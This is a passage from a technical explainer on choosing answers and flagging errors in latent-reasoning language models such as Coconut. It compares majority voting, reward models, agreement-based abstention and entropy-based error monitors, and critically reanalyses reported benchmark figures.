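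## Using agreement among trajectories to choose answers or flag errors

A user who has sampled several trajectories can return the most common answer, score the candidates and return the best one, or decline to answer when the samples disagree. Voting and scoring can succeed only if at least one trajectory leads to the correct answer, so their accuracy can't exceed coverage. Declining can work even when every sample is wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ.

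### Why voting recovers so little

Wang and colleagues ran their GPT-2 Coconut model on GSM8K with dropout on and took a vote over 32 trajectories per question. Voting gave 32.15% accuracy, compared with 31.08% for one trajectory. The correct answer appeared in at least one trajectory on 586 of 1,319 questions (44.43% coverage) but won the vote on only 424, which is 14 more than a single trajectory got right. The deterministic run was slightly more accurate than a single trajectory with dropout, so voting may have gained almost nothing over it.

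Compared with an average run, a vote gains

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big(\mathbb{I}\{a^* \text{ wins the vote}\} - p(a^*\mid x)\Big)$$

where $p(a^*\mid x)$ is the share of runs that give the correct answer. If 60% of the runs on a question are right, the correct answer wins and the vote adds 40 percentage points on that question. If only 30% are right and a wrong answer has 50%, the vote loses 30 points, because a single run would at least have been right some of the time. For Coconut, these gains and losses nearly cancelled. The average run was right 9.84 times in 32, or 30.8% of the time, so the vote gained 1.4 points over it.

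Wang and colleagues attribute the weak result to the balance between right and wrong answers. On average, 9.84 of the 32 answers were correct, while the most common wrong answer appeared 15.88 times. These averages are not conclusive, because they include the 55.57% of questions on which no run was right. The same averages could occur even if the vote chose the correct answer on every question where at least one run produced it.

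The counts do show how often the model repeats the same wrong answer. Questions with at least one correct run can account for at most 0.4443 × 32 − 9.84 = 4.4 of the 15.88 votes. The remaining 11.5 must come from questions the model never got right, where the leading wrong answer therefore averaged at least 11.5 / 0.5557 ≈ 20.7 votes out of 32. On a typical question in this group, more dropout samples might produce a correct answer, but the leading wrong answer would still get more votes.

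Latent reasoning may not be the only reason that voting fails here, because GPT-2 also gains little from voting when it reasons in text. When Cui and colleagues sampled everything after the first written step 100 times, coverage was 62.17%, but the vote was right on only 44.12% of questions, barely above the model's ordinary accuracy of 43.56%. When their improved Coconut did one step in latent thoughts and sampled the rest as text, the vote was right 44.20% of the time, compared with 39.42% when all the reasoning was latent. They give no greedy accuracy for the mixed version, so the difference may come from better reasoning in text rather than better voting.

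### Scoring the candidates

The simplest score is the probability the model assigns to its answer after each trajectory. Wang and colleagues chose the most confident of 32 answers and got an accuracy of 30.71%, slightly worse than a single run. The duck problem shows how this can happen. The model assigns a probability of 90% to 18 after route 1 and to 24 after route 3, so confidence doesn't show which is right.

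Calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy across questions. Wang and colleagues' test doesn't measure this, although they conclude that Coconut is poorly calibrated. A model could have suitably low confidence on hard questions and still be unable to distinguish a good trajectory from a bad one on the same question.

They also trained reward models, which learn from examples to score reasoning. Another model can't interpret Coconut's vectors, so they added small scoring heads to Coconut itself. Their outcome model predicts whether a whole trajectory leads to the correct answer, and their process model scores each of the six thoughts. To label a thought, they continued the reasoning from it ten times. The hard label is positive if any continuation reaches the correct answer, and the soft label is the fraction that do. The hard label is lenient, since a thought that leads to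 the correct answer only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of a positive label.

| Trajectories | Vote | Answer confidence | Process model, hard labels | Process model, soft labels | Outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.08% | 31.08% | 31.08% | 31.08% | 31.08% |
| 2 | 31.01% | 31.08% | 31.69% | 30.86% | 31.61% |
| 4 | 31.61% | 30.48% | 32.45% | 32.37% | 32.15% |
| 8 | 31.24% | 29.87% | 33.06% | 32.52% | 31.46% |
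| 16 | 32.15% | 31.39% | 33.36% | 32.37% | 32.37% |
| 32 | 32.15% | 30.71% | 32.83% | 33.28% | 31.39% |

The best result, 33.36%, is 2.3 points above a single run with dropout, while coverage at 16 trajectories was 11.5 points above that single run. Picking the highest number from the table slightly overstates the method's benefit. The drop from 33.36% to 32.83% at 32 trajectories is only seven questions and may be chance.

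The reward models did learn to tell correct answers from wrong ones to some extent. On a test set of 3,014 answers, of which 18.48% were correct, the outcome model recognised 75.76% of the correct answers and 73.26% of the wrong ones. Only 39.11% of the answers it accepted were correct, because wrong answers were so common, but this is still about twice the base rate.

However, such results may not show that a reward model can choose among candidate answers. The model could get them by detecting hard questions and giving every answer to those questions a low score. That would help it sort answers to different questions, but not choose between two answers to the same question.

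### Do right and wrong thoughts look alike?

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation by comparing correct and incorrect thoughts. They measured how evenly the vectors use their dimensions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.0134 for correct thoughts and 0.0130 for incorrect ones. They also measured how few coordinates carry most of the signal, and got 0.21 and 0.22. The two groups mixed completely in a two-dimensional projection, and their trajectories barely differed in curvature or straightness. The researchers infer that Coconut's training, which never supervises the thoughts directly, produces no differences that a reward model could use to separate the two groups.

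That conclusion goes further than the measurements allow. The first two measures describe the shape of a cloud of points, not its position. Two clouds of the same shape could lie side by side, and a classifier could easily tell them apart. A single useful direction among 768 could also disappear in a two-dimensional projection.

One measure did differ, the thoughts' average distance from their common centre. Among trajectories on which the process model judged every step correctly, it was 20.72 for correct trajectories and 18.55 for incorrect ones. The higher value means that the thoughts in correct trajectories were more spread out, although Wang and colleagues describe these trajectories as more concentrated. The difference is 1.14 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions, though they call it small. It may not hold in general, because the subset leaves out every trajectory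 with a step the process model misjudged, and over all trajectories the difference was only 0.17 standard deviations. Similarly, Duraipandian and colleagues found that Coconut was more often right when it did more work in latent space.

### The Latent Reward Model

You and colleagues trained a reward model for GPT-2 Coconut that compares candidates for the same question:

1. For each training question, the software samples eight trajectories with 20% dropout.
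2. It continues 128 times from every thought and records the share of correct answers, $y$.
3. It discards questions on which all eight trajectories are right or all are wrong.
4. A copy of Coconut with a scoring head gives the $t$-th thought of trajectory $n$ a score $r_t^{(n)}$.
5. A softmax compares the scores of all the trajectories at the same step, and training raises the probability of the thoughts with high $y$.

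In symbols, the last step is

$$p_t^{(n)} = \frac{\exp(r_t^{(n)})}{\sum_{m}\exp(r_t^{(m)})}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_t\sum_n y_t^{(n)}\log p_t^{(n)}$$

The probabilities given to candidate thoughts depend only on the differences between their scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 12 and 11. The model therefore can't reduce its loss by shifting all the scores according to how hard a question is. It has to find differences between the candidates. This also makes the scores unsuitable for deciding when to decline to answer, because an answer that scores 12 on one question isn't necessarily more likely to be correct than an answer that scores 2 on another.

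At test time, the software adds each trajectory's six scores and returns the answer from the one with the highest total. The next table compares this method with simpler versions and with one deterministic run.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Reward Model | 35.4% | 7.8% |
| Same, but judging each thought separately in training | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Same, but labelling thoughts only by the trajectory's final answer | 30.7% | 6.0% |
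| Untrained scoring head | 28.9% | 5.8% |
| Majority vote | 33.6% | 6.1% |
| One deterministic run | 34.0% | 7.0% |

On GSM8K, the reward model was 1.8 points more accurate than voting and 1.4 points more accurate than a single run without dropout, so voting did slightly worse than the single run. An untrained scoring head should choose more or less at random, so its 28.9% accuracy suggests that 20% dropout lowers a single run's accuracy by about five points. Most of the reward model's improvement over random choice therefore recovers accuracy lost to dropout.

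Other results from You and colleagues are similarly modest. With four trajectories, choosing answers with the reward model gave 34.5% accuracy, while coverage was 46.7%. When they let the number of thoughts vary between four and six, accuracy rose from 32.44% for a deterministic run to 33.81% with four trajectories and 34.04% with 16. On GSM8K, using the scores to drop weak trajectories partway through worked about as well as scoring complete trajectories. It worked less well on GSM-Hard, where early scores were probably less reliable. Scoring 32 trajectories takes only 0.39 seconds per question.

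### Whether the two studies conflict

Wang and colleagues present their reward models as a near failure, while You and colleagues present theirs as a success, but their results are similar. With eight trajectories, Wang and colleagues' hard-label process model beat voting by 1.8 points (33.06 versus 31.24), the same margin as You and colleagues' Latent Reward Model.

The sample count is uncertain because You et al. give eight trajectories in the text and the table row but 32 in the table's caption. Eight seems more likely. If 32 is right, the corresponding margins for the process model are 0.7 points with hard labels and 1.1 with soft ones, so the Latent Reward Model would have a small advantage.

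The studies disagree about training. You and colleagues found that judging thoughts separately was no better than voting, while Wang and colleagues got their whole gain from judging them separately. The studies may have used different dropout rates, labels and trained models, and 1.8 points is about 24 questions. A fair test would train both kinds of reward model on the same Coconut model and the same trajectories. Until someone does that, the comparison within the second study is reasonable evidence for contrastive training. Neither study recovers more than a small part of the available coverage.

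### Declining to answer when samples disagree

A user can set a threshold, such as four matching answers out of five, and have the system answer only the questions that meet it. The result then needs two numbers: the share of questions that the system answers, or answer rate, and its accuracy on them. (Papers on this subject often call the answer rate "coverage", but it is unrelated to pass@N.)

In May 2026, Jerge and Evans tested this with NoisyCoconut on five ordinary language models. They ran each model five times per question, with up to eight latent steps and an initial noise vector a fifth as long as the hidden state. The model then wrote its reasoning and answer in text. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K. The last two columns show what happens if the system answers only at that level of agreement or higher.

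| Matching answers | Questions | Accuracy at this level | Answer rate | Accuracy on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 314 | 95.2% | 39.3% | 95.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 110 | 83.6% | 53.0% | 92.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 125 | 68.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 142 | 26.1% | 86.4% | 74.4% |
| No clear winner | 109 | 21.1% | 100% | 67.1% |

A single ordinary run was right 62.0% of the time. Jerge and Evans give an answer rate of 31.4% for unanimous answers, assuming 1,000 questions, but their counts for this model add up to 800, so the rate should be 39.3%.

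The rise from 62.0% to 95.2% is mostly a selection effect. When the system answers every question, its accuracy is 67.1%, so combining five runs improved the answers by about five points. The other 28 points come from leaving questions out. The questions on which all five runs agree tend to be easy, and a single run would also have got many of them right.

The single run gave 496 correct answers and 304 wrong ones, while the unanimity rule gave 299 correct and 15 wrong. The rule therefore avoided 289 errors but lost 197 correct answers, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

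Selection can also explain why the weaker models seemed to catch up with the stronger ones. All five exceeded 90% on GSM8K at full agreement, but each was scored only on the questions where its own runs all agreed. Jerge and Evans speculate that the method might bring out abilities that weaker models use inconsistently. Testing this would require comparing unanimous answers with those from a single run on the same questions.

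Agreement was less reliable on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For four of the models, unanimous answers were right between 77% and 87% of the time. For gpt-oss-20B, they were right only 39.1% of the time, barely above the 36.8% accuracy of a single run, and its runs were unanimous on nearly half the questions. The same model's unanimous answers on GSM8K were right 95.1% of the time, so an agreement threshold that works on one benchmark can fail on another.

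### How much of the signal comes from latent noise

Jerge and Evans tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. One ordinary run scored 71.0%, while five runs combined scored 76.4% without latent noise and 78.2% with it. Without noise, five fully greedy runs would all give the same answer, so combining them couldn't improve on a single run. The noise-free runs must therefore have differed for another reason, probably because the model sampled its written reasoning. If so, ordinary token sampling accounts for 5.4 of the 7.2 points gained over a single run.

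This comparison covers accuracy when the system answers every question. Jerge and Evans don't report how accurate unanimous answers were without latent noise. Their results therefore support declining to answer when trajectories disagree, but they don't show that latent noise gives a better signal than ordinary token sampling.

### What transfer to Coconut would require

Coconut has no written reasoning in which runs could diverge, so any useful disagreement would have to come from its latent thoughts. The 16-sample test by Ouali and colleagues puts an upper limit on how often unanimous answers would be right. Their 1-billion-parameter Coconut answered 36.0% of questions correctly without noise, and on about 22% of questions, all 16 noisy samples repeated a wrong answer. Even if the samples had also repeated every correct answer, unanimous answers would have been right only 36 / (36 + 22)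 ≈ 62% of the time. The same calculation gives at most 71% for CODI and 67% for PCCoT.

Unanimity would still be informative, since 62% is well above 36%, but 62% is far below the 95% that DeepSeek reached. A stronger disturbance would remove some of the agreement on correct answers as well as on repeated errors, so a user would have to measure both effects on held-out questions.

Any such test should also compare agreement with signals that require less computation, at the same answer rate. The obvious one is the probability of the deterministic answer, which takes a single run. If withholding the least probable 60% of answers works as well as withholding answers when trajectories disagree, the extra trajectories are unnecessary.

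Unanimous answers can be wrong even when they come from different models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured accuracy on questions where four models from different families all agreed. Their answers were 99.5% correct on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, with an answer rate of 85%. But on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two harder question-answering benchmarks, unanimous answers were only 76.9% and 70.2% correct, because the models shared errors. Sixteen trajectories from a single model are likely to share more errors than four different models do.

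### Semantic entropy on answer-only samples

A semantic-entropy monitor uses the entropy of the grouped answers as a warning score. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false statements by language models, describes a version in which a second model puts two responses in the same group if each implies the other. The monitor then divides the entropy by its maximum possible value.

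Suppose a Coconut model takes route 3 on the duck problem and leaves out the breakfast. Ten answer-only samples give the wrong answer, 24, nine times and 20 once. Dividing their entropy of 0.33 nats by the ten-sample maximum of 2.30 gives a score of 0.14, which would suggest a reliable answer. The correct route would get the same score if it gave 18 nine times and 20 once.

Nearly all answer-only samples may therefore agree because they share a trajectory, not because the model knows the answer. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes a similar weakness in ordinary models: measures based on variation in meaning provide little evidence when responses repeat the same wrong meaning. It addresses this by adding token probabilities from all the responses, though confident, consistent errors remain hard to catch. For Coconut, this wouldn't solve the problem because the token probabilities from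 answer-only samples would come from the same trajectory.

The monitor could still catch some errors, because a model may well be less sure of its answer on questions it gets wrong. Answer-only samples also don't always agree, since the improved GPT-2 Coconut averaged 15.8 distinct answers per question. But Cui and colleagues only counted the answers and didn't test whether the model was right more often on questions where it gave fewer of them, which a user of the monitor needs to know.

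Results from models that reason in text suggest that uncertainty in the final answer can be a poor signal of error. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering questions about images. It scored measures of uncertainty by AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. Entropy over the reasoning tokens scored 0.786, but entropy over the answer tokens scored below chance, apparently because the models could be more certain of wrong answers than of right ones once they had finished reasoning. Coconut has no reasoning tokens to measure, so a monitor would need to vary the trajectory or examine the latent thoughts directly.

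### Error flags that read the latent states

The classifier that Du and colleagues trained to recognise good trajectories in Huginn could also flag errors. They tested it on school arithmetic (SVAMP) and programming problems (MBPP), giving it between one and 32 steps of the latent computation. It distinguished correct from incorrect runs well, and more steps improved its predictions. This result contrasts with the near-identical thoughts that Wang and colleagues describe, but Huginn is a much larger model with a different kind of latent loop. A trained classifier can also find patterns that summary measures of shape miss.

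The outcome model from Wang and colleagues may be more useful for flagging errors than for choosing answers. It can recognise hard questions, which helps a system decide when to decline but not how to rank candidate answers. Their test gives early evidence of this use. The outcome model accepted about 36% of the answers, and 39% of those were correct, compared with 18% overall. However, the test set kept only one copy of each distinct answer per question, which makes wrong answers more common than in normal use. A proper test would use the reasoning model's ordinary deterministic answers.

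Stable latent reasoning isn't a safe substitute for such a classifier. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) sorted 500 predictions by whether the model's internal reasoning was stable. Of the 100 stable predictions, 56 were correct, compared with 249 of the 400 unstable ones (62%). The model reasoned in its ordinary activations rather than in continuous thoughts, so these percentages don't apply to Coconut.

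### Questions to ask of a reported score

Anyone judging a self-consistency result for a latent model should ask:

- **Where did the randomness enter?** It may have entered in the answer tokens, the latent thoughts or written reasoning that follows them. If only the answers varied, a high score says nothing about other trajectories. If several things varied at once, a control run should leave out the latent noise.
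- **Was the baseline greedy or noisy?** With the GPT-2 figures above, the Latent Reward Model gains 6.5 points over an untrained scoring head on noisy trajectories but only 1.4 over a deterministic run. A user who could simply turn the noise off should care about the second number.
- **Did coverage improve, or accuracy?** Higher coverage helps only someone who can recognise the correct answer, for example by checking it with a program. Otherwise, the relevant number is the accuracy of the one answer that the system returns.
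- **How many questions did the system decline?** An accuracy figure for unanimous answers needs its answer rate, and the accuracy of a single deterministic run on the same questions.
- **Which questions determined the settings?** If the noise level, threshold or number of samples came from the test questions, the result is likely to be too good.
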